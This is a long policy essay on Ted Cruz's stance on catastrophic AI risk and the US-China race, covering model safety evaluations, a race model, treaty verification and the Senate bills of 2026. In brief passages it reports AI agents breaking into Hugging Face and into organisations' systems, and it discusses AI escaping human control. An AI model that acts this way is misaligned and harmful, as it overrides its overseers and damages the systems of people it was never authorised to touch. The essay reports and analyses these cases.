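The claim that China has no safeguards misdescribes its laws. Binding rules on generative AI took effect there in August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. No American federal law required anything comparable when those rules took effect.

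Much of this is censorship. The regulator checks whether a chatbot will say something that undermines the Communist Party, and a model could pass that test and still be good at designing a pathogen or evading human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a government-backed document whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law.

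The practices of AI companies are better evidence for Cruz's argument. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

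Kimi K3, released in July, helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its maker planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as Z.ai had done with GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter the model to remove any refusals.

So Cruz is roughly right that leading Chinese models have weaker protection against dangerous use, though for now they are also less dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the latest frontier models. But if Chinese companies copy American advances within months and release the resulting models, speeding up the American industry also speeds up progress in poorly protected models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the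 best open-weight models of early 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

These tests measure whether a model will help a person do harm. They have little to do with the danger Cruz had asked Musk about, which was an AI like Skynet doing harm that nobody had asked for. The best-documented failures of that kind in 2026 are American. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. American companies may simply look harder and publish more, but nothing so far suggests that being American makes a model easier to control.

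### Obedient and uncontrolled AI

"Killer robots" can mean weapons that obey a government or machines that obey nobody, and Cruz's argument depends on which he means.

If AI obeys its makers, it matters a great deal which country builds it. A government with far better AI than any other could watch its whole population, break into foreign networks and win wars easily. Few people outside the Chinese government would be indifferent about whether the Communist Party had that power. Cruz describes this danger in *Will AI’s Future be American?*, an opinion piece from September 2025, where he writes that losing the race leads to "state-run surveillance and coercion".

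If AI escapes human control, people are in danger no matter which country built it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit in Austin, made this point to the Houston Chronicle in 2025, saying "we're in the same boat" whether China or America develops something that leads to catastrophe. He had just been explaining how Cruz thinks, so it isn't clear whether this was his own view or his summary of Cruz's.

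People can draw opposite conclusions from the remark. One is that it's pointless to win a race to build AI if the AI kills the winner. The other is that American restraint saves nobody if China builds it anyway, so America may as well have the benefits in the meantime.

The second conclusion is hasty. Suppose that America and China each have a 10 percent chance of building an AI that wipes out humanity, and that the two chances are independent. The total risk is 19 percent. If America stops, the risk falls to 10 percent, even if China continues. American restraint would be useless only if China were certain to cause the disaster anyway, or if stopping made the Chinese project dangerous enough to offset the reduction in risk.

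Cruz switches between the two dangers without saying so. He asked Musk how likely robots were to annihilate humanity, and when Musk gave him a probability, he responded by talking about a foreign rival. In PolitiQuote's *AI is here. It is coming. We have a binary choice*, he says that either America or China wins, which leaves out the possibility that both lose.

President Trump's answer to a similar question that week has the same gap. Kovacic Gonzalez reports that he said there would always be some little mechanism for stopping a robot that somebody didn't like. That is enough for obedient robots, but people worried about loss of control doubt that the mechanism will work.

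### Defence and values

Cruz's best reply is about defence, because it explains why nationality would still matter somewhat even when an AI is out of control. If a Chinese system escaped and began breaking into power grids, Americans would want models good enough to find the weak points first and repair them. A country that had stopped improving its AI two years earlier would have to defend itself with outdated models. At the pace METR measured, even a six-month lead lets a model handle tasks about three times as long.

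This works only if the American model is under control, since a misaligned model would be another attacker. A country could also keep improving its cyberdefences while pausing work on more general systems, although the two overlap because the best general models also tend to be the best at finding software flaws.

His other reply is that AI will reflect the values of whichever nation wins the race, which he said in September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Townhall (2026) quotes a June post in which he contrasts free markets and free speech with surveillance, propaganda and social control.

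The argument has some merit. Developers do shape how a model behaves, and Chinese chatbots are reluctant to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. If Musk is right that AI will end up in charge, an AI that learned to value free speech would be better than one that learned to suppress it. But that depends on solving alignment, and Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The values argument is strongest if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, because hurrying is riskier the harder alignment is.

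The phrase "American values" also doesn't specify which Americans would control AI. An American lead would put the technology in the hands of a few companies and whoever is president. Nellis, who founded an AI company and sold it in 2025, fears that a handful of extremely rich people will use AI to multiply their wealth and power, and he says the talk of China "was written by Big Tech". That is an accusation about motives, and the Chinese government would be dangerous with superintelligence even if the accusation is true. But the worry about concentrated power is fair, and it applies to AI that obeys the people who control it, the case where Cruz's argument is otherwise strongest.

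### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, is the standard mathematical treatment of such a race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

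A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The team behind can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. It will do so if that gives it more than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford this much safety before its rival is tempted to gamble:

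s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe.

Part of this supports Cruz, because a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. But the leader has to give up some of the lead to be cautious, and Cruz mainly wants to keep it. In the formula, enmity also reduces safety as much as a narrow lead does, and Cruz's enmity is high. He told Fox News Digital that losing to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The closer both countries come to believing this about each other, the less room the leader has for caution.

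More surprisingly, disaster in the model can be more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 percent on average, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skimping on safety would put it in front. Public rankings of American and Chinese AI models may have a little of this effect. Adding a third team to the race in which no team knows any capability also raises the chance from 50 to 67 percent.

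Extra teams are a problem for Cruz's argument because the United States has several. On the Artificial Analysis index that Qi discusses, the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's. America may be six months ahead of China, but no American company is six months ahead of the others, so none can slow down by that much without losing its place. The country can use its lead for safety only if something, such as a law or an agreement between the companies, makes them slow down together.

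The model is very simple. It assumes that one winner takes everything and that the teams can't make agreements or inspect each other. It shows how sensible people could end up taking a risk that none of them wanted, but it can't be used to estimate the actual odds.

### When racing pays

A small example shows what Cruz has to believe. The probabilities in it are invented. Suppose that racing raises the chance that America leads from 50 to 80 percent, and raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 20 percent. Give an American-led future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and let w be the value of a Chinese-led future. Then

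- without racing, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5w)
- with racing, it is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2w)

Racing is better if 0.64 + 0.16w is more than 0.45 + 0.45w, which is true when w is below 0.19/0.29, or about 66 percent. So someone should race if they think a Chinese-led future would be worth half as much as an American-led one, but not if they think it would be worth three quarters as much.

The answer is sensitive to how much racing is supposed to change the risk and the chance of an American lead. The table shows how low w has to be, with the risk without racing fixed at 10 percent and the chance of an American lead with racing fixed at 80 percent.

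| Chance of an American lead without racing | Racing raises extinction risk to 15% | To 20% | To 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 91% | Below 82% | Below 66% |
| 50% | Below 82% | Below 66% | Below 35% |
| 70% | Below 50% | Below 9% | Never pays |

Cruz's position is close to the top row, since he thinks a pause would give China the lead. If America would probably stay ahead even after slowing down, there is almost no case for racing unless racing adds little risk. America could plausibly stay ahead if it started with a six-month lead and slowed only modestly.

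People will disagree widely about w. Cruz could fairly say that a worldwide dictatorship equipped with superintelligence might never end, which would make it an existential catastrophe too and put w close to zero. But 1.4 billion people live under the Chinese government today, and few of them would say their lives are no better than death. Most of humanity is neither American nor Chinese and might put w much closer to 1 than Cruz would, though they too would bear a 20 percent risk of extinction.

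The example also assumes that the leader controls its AI in every future where people survive. In the futures Musk considers likely, where people survive but AI is in charge, it is less clear what "American-led" would mean.

### Mutual limits

In both of the example's options, China keeps racing. If both countries slowed down, America could keep its 80 percent chance of leading while the extinction risk stayed at 10 percent. That would be better than racing, however good or bad a Chinese-led future would be, so the case for racing depends on whether such a deal is possible.

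Cruz treats China's refusal as a fact. Neither account of the Politico interview mentions him asking for China's terms or suggesting that anyone should. Nellis wants the president to negotiate a pact on how countries develop AI and robots, though he admits he doesn't have a framework for one. China has its own reasons to be interested. It is behind and may be losing the race. Its government also doesn't tolerate chatbots that disobey it, so it presumably wouldn't want a superintelligence that might.

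In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. But neither the agreement nor the proposal limits how capable AI may become.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is probably the most detailed proposal for doing that. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Members would keep using existing AI. Because they wouldn't trust each other, the plan relies on tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them.

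It makes sense to track chips because very few factories can make the most advanced ones and the data centres that use them are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the training runs the owner had declared, without the owner handing over the model.

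The United States could offer to stop on the condition that China stops first and inspectors confirm it. Cruz's objection to a pause doesn't apply to this offer, since China would gain nothing by refusing it and continuing to race.

The harder objections are about cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into each other's missile bases under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and the inspections worked well for many years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. AI might be more like biological weapons than missiles, because a country could hide some chips before tracking began or run a secret programme in a military data centre that it refused to open. When the lead is only six months, a rival that cheated for a year before anyone noticed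 could overtake the leader.

Limits on computing power also get weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. A cap that was safe in one year might allow something dangerous a few years later. The proposal therefore also restricts research, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre because ideas don't need a building or an electricity supply. The proposal acknowledges that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

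## What Cruz and the Senate did next

When Griffin asked on *The View* what Congress was going to do, Cruz was already negotiating with two other senators over a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. This was a change for Cruz, who had spent most of the previous two years trying to stop governments from regulating AI.

### Cruz's record before September 2026

Cruz showed his scepticism more by opposing regulation than by what he said about the danger. In a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article, he and former senator Phil Gramm criticised President Biden's executive order on AI and presented Bill Clinton's light-touch approach to the early internet as a better model. In May 2025, about seven weeks after the interview with Musk, Cruz asked Sam Altman at a committee hearing how much it would harm the US in the race with China if companies needed government approval in advance, and Altman said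 it would be disastrous.

Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget package that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. When federal law overrides state laws, which is called preemption, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, but this package contained no such rule for AI. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a speech to the Senate on 3 June, Merkley (2025) objected to a blanket ban nearly 300 pages into a bill with no plan for dealing with the risks.

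Cruz took charge of the ban in the Senate. The budget procedure allows only measures that affect federal money, so he made compliance a condition for states to receive certain broadband funds. To win votes, he agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The count exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption, because even Cruz, its main advocate, had given up on that version by then and voted with the majority.

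Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act that September. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch what happens. Under his bill, it would work like this:

1. A company asks the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change a federal rule that gets in the way of its AI product. It has to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them.
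2. The office sends the request to the agency that enforces the rule, which has 90 days to decide.
3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the head of the White House office, who can overrule the agency.
4. A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it for up to ten years in total.
5. The office reports to Congress every year on which rules it should change permanently.

The sandbox could matter a lot for an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans, because detailed federal rules already cover medicine and banking. It has little to do with the risk Musk described, because no federal rule in 2025 was meant to stop AI from destroying humanity. The sandbox therefore had no such rule to waive, and the bill wouldn't have created one.

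Preemption came back several times after the Senate's vote. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Unlike the 2025 ban, the proposal would require large developers to publish a safety framework in return for preemption. The framework would have to address whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

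Cruz did support some rules for AI companies to protect children from familiar harms. His CHATBOT Act, which the American Action Forum lists among the AI bills before the Senate, would require parental controls for children who use chatbots and a parent's consent for teenagers. It would also ban advertising targeted at either group.

### The draft bill

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported early on 10 September, the morning after Cruz appeared on *The View*, that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota).

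Reuters obtained the outline over the next few days from Senate aides and lobbyists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the first report, from 11 September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

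Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

The bill's strictness would have depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish. Lawyers usually judge whether a precaution is reasonable by what a careful company in the same business would do. That test is hard to apply when a careful company might not build the product at all. Hubinger had just said publicly that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A commerce secretary could read that as an admission that the company had failed in its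 duty, or decide that trying its best was enough.

The power to block models was a big change for Cruz. A company could release a model unless the government stepped in, so the power stops short of the prior approval that he had invited Altman to condemn in 2025. But it would let officials keep an American model off the market while Chinese companies went on releasing theirs, the kind of outcome he had warned about for two years. Thune defended the idea against that objection, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

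Cruz was a co-author of a draft bill with Klobuchar and Thune. Some press reports call him a co-sponsor, but a bill can have co-sponsors only once it is introduced, and nobody had introduced this one. *Roll Call's AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails (2026)* reported on 15 September that Cruz was "also working on" the Thune-Klobuchar bill and that they had yet to release it. Two weeks later the negotiators still didn't know whether they could introduce it before the election. The confusion may come from an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability, which Thune and Klobuchar introduced in the previous Congress and the Commerce Committee approved. The two senators' aides said the new draft built on it.

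### Opposition from both sides

Trump was the biggest obstacle to a new law. On social media he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said on 14 September that existing law gave the government enough power over the companies, which suggested he wouldn't sign a new one. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the companies could police themselves.

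Republican senators were more worried about AI than Trump was, but most were in little hurry to legislate. Thune said he would see whether the bill got "any traction". John Barrasso, who counts votes for the Republicans, didn't expect a vote on AI in the short time before the election. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then make law. Several senators said AI regulation hardly came up at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

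The other side thought the draft might do too little. On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Musk signed. They made three demands:

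- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent auditors should test advanced models, and companies should have no right to refuse.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The letter describes the risks from the most advanced systems as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" but gives no probability. It cites whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents as evidence.

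Its third demand conflicted directly with the draft. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. She had given the negotiators some feedback but wasn't part of the talks. Her absence may have helped the three negotiators agree, but it made the committee less likely to support the result. Cruz seemed aware of the problem when Roll Call asked him about a possible markup, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it. He said his committee was "working hard", but "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"

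Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks were at a standstill, and both Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out any committee action before the election. Cruz said a markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he added. The day before, News From The States had reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one about electricity bills.

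### Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Board

Later on 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill of his own by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Unanimous consent skips the committee, the debate and the vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Senators often use it for bills they expect the other party to block, because it forces an opponent to say no in public.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would have had to:

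- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
- put a safety plan in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

It went well beyond a bill that Warner had introduced earlier in the year. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the earlier bill would have given the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, but would not have required government approval or made companies fix anything the agency found. Even that bill was stricter than the White House's arrangement at the time, under which companies could choose to submit a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

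Cruz objected to the bill, telling the Senate that it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the concerns behind the warnings about AI and was still working on a catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

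The complaint about haste is fair, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that had no number yet and had not had a hearing. The complaint about closed doors is less convincing from Cruz, because his own negotiations had produced no public text and excluded his committee's senior Democrat.

His preference for judges matters because a board that writes the standards, tests the models and punishes the companies has a great deal of power over a few firms. A president could use that power against a company he disliked. Courts would be a real check on this, but how well they worked would depend largely on who has to sue. If the government can block a model and the company has to challenge the decision, the model stays off the market during the case. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the company may be able to release the model in the meantime. The outline that Reuters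 reported was closer to the first arrangement, though the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The race with China is a weaker reason to reject this particular bill. Forty-five days is about a quarter of the six-month lead Cruz describes, and the actual delay would often be shorter, because companies could give the board access while they finished their own tests. If Musk is right that Anthropic had Mythos ready months before releasing it, a 45-day rule might not have delayed it at all.

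Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Hawley, a Republican, also disagreed with Cruz. In The Washington Post that day, he called for mandatory testing of models before release, for national security reasons. His bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the testing.

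### The White House accord

At almost the same time, Trump was having lunch with the heads of the AI companies, including Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Musk stood with Trump when the president spoke to reporters afterwards. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

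Trump and the executives signed a set of voluntary commitments that day. Roll Call calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while later coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) The agreement makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, lists steps for doing so, and leaves open the possibility that the government will eventually make those steps compulsory. Johnson said it provided for strong internal controls and several layers of review.

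Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had agreed to the accord's first deadlines. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

These are the only AI safety commitments with dates that came out of Washington that autumn. They may do some good, since an outside auditor can find things that employees have missed or would rather not report. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and it mainly risks embarrassment if it breaks a voluntary promise.

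### After the election

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards, and companies could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would have to cover loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from their test environments. In a post on X, Cruz had said his own talks were about biological and nuclear threats, where the danger is mostly that people will misuse AI.

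The framework has no legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said it might become several bills, with penalties to be worked out later. Cantwell chaired the committee before Cruz and could again if Democrats won the Senate, so her plan mattered more than a minority senator's proposal usually does.

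Anthropic also had a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October after the company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is quite close to what Cruz had asked for on the Senate floor. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". The word "imminent" may be the bigger problem, because a model that might help to cause a disaster in three years could be very dangerous without meeting that test.

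Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship in January. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were already debating how to pass safeguards quickly in the new Congress. They had less reason to accept preemption in a lame-duck deal with Cruz because they could wait six weeks and write the bill themselves.

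*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, not including the one Cruz had been negotiating. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the September draft.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
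|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's draft, as reported in September | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | It blocks the model, and the company can go to court | Some overridden |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Kept |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised bill) | Independent organisations | It blocks dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Kept |
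| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary blocks the model | Kept |

The 2025 budget package, Trahan's first draft and Cruz's talks had all included preemption of state laws, but none of the new bills overrides stronger state laws. Trahan's original Republican partner, Obernolte, had not joined her revised version. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, had a Republican backer, Maloy of Utah.

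The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger that Cruz asked Musk about. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would be handling tasks about 32 times as long after those 18 months as when the bill passed.

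Any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Cruz last set out his position in September, when he said he wanted a law on catastrophic risk, provided it gave judges a role, dealt with state laws and had support from both parties.

### Whether the figure influenced any of this

Cruz first heard Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent in March 2025, but it did not make him a supporter of AI regulation at the time. Over the next six months, he fought for a ban on state AI laws and introduced a bill to waive federal rules.

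Repeating the figure on *The View* can't have caused Cruz's later change of position, because the talks were already under way. Stan reports that Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess and cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. The broadcast may have added slightly to the pressure on the Senate, but most of it already existed because of Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacking incidents, which Reuters and the coalition letter both cite. An election was also eight weeks away.

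A slower influence on Cruz himself is harder to rule out. He still remembered the exchange a year and a half later, and recounted it when someone asked him about extinction. Hearing such odds from Musk might make a person take a warning like Coxon's more seriously. But when Cruz gave the Senate his reasons on 29 September, he talked about judges, state laws and China, and did not mention how likely a catastrophe was.

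Cruz's objection to Warner's bill doesn't show that he disbelieves the figure, either. He could accept Musk's odds and still think that a badly designed board would make things worse, or that slowing down would give China the lead. The text of his own bill would be better evidence. If it covered AI that escapes human control, as well as terrorists who use AI to make weapons, that would at least suggest he had been thinking about the question he put to Musk.
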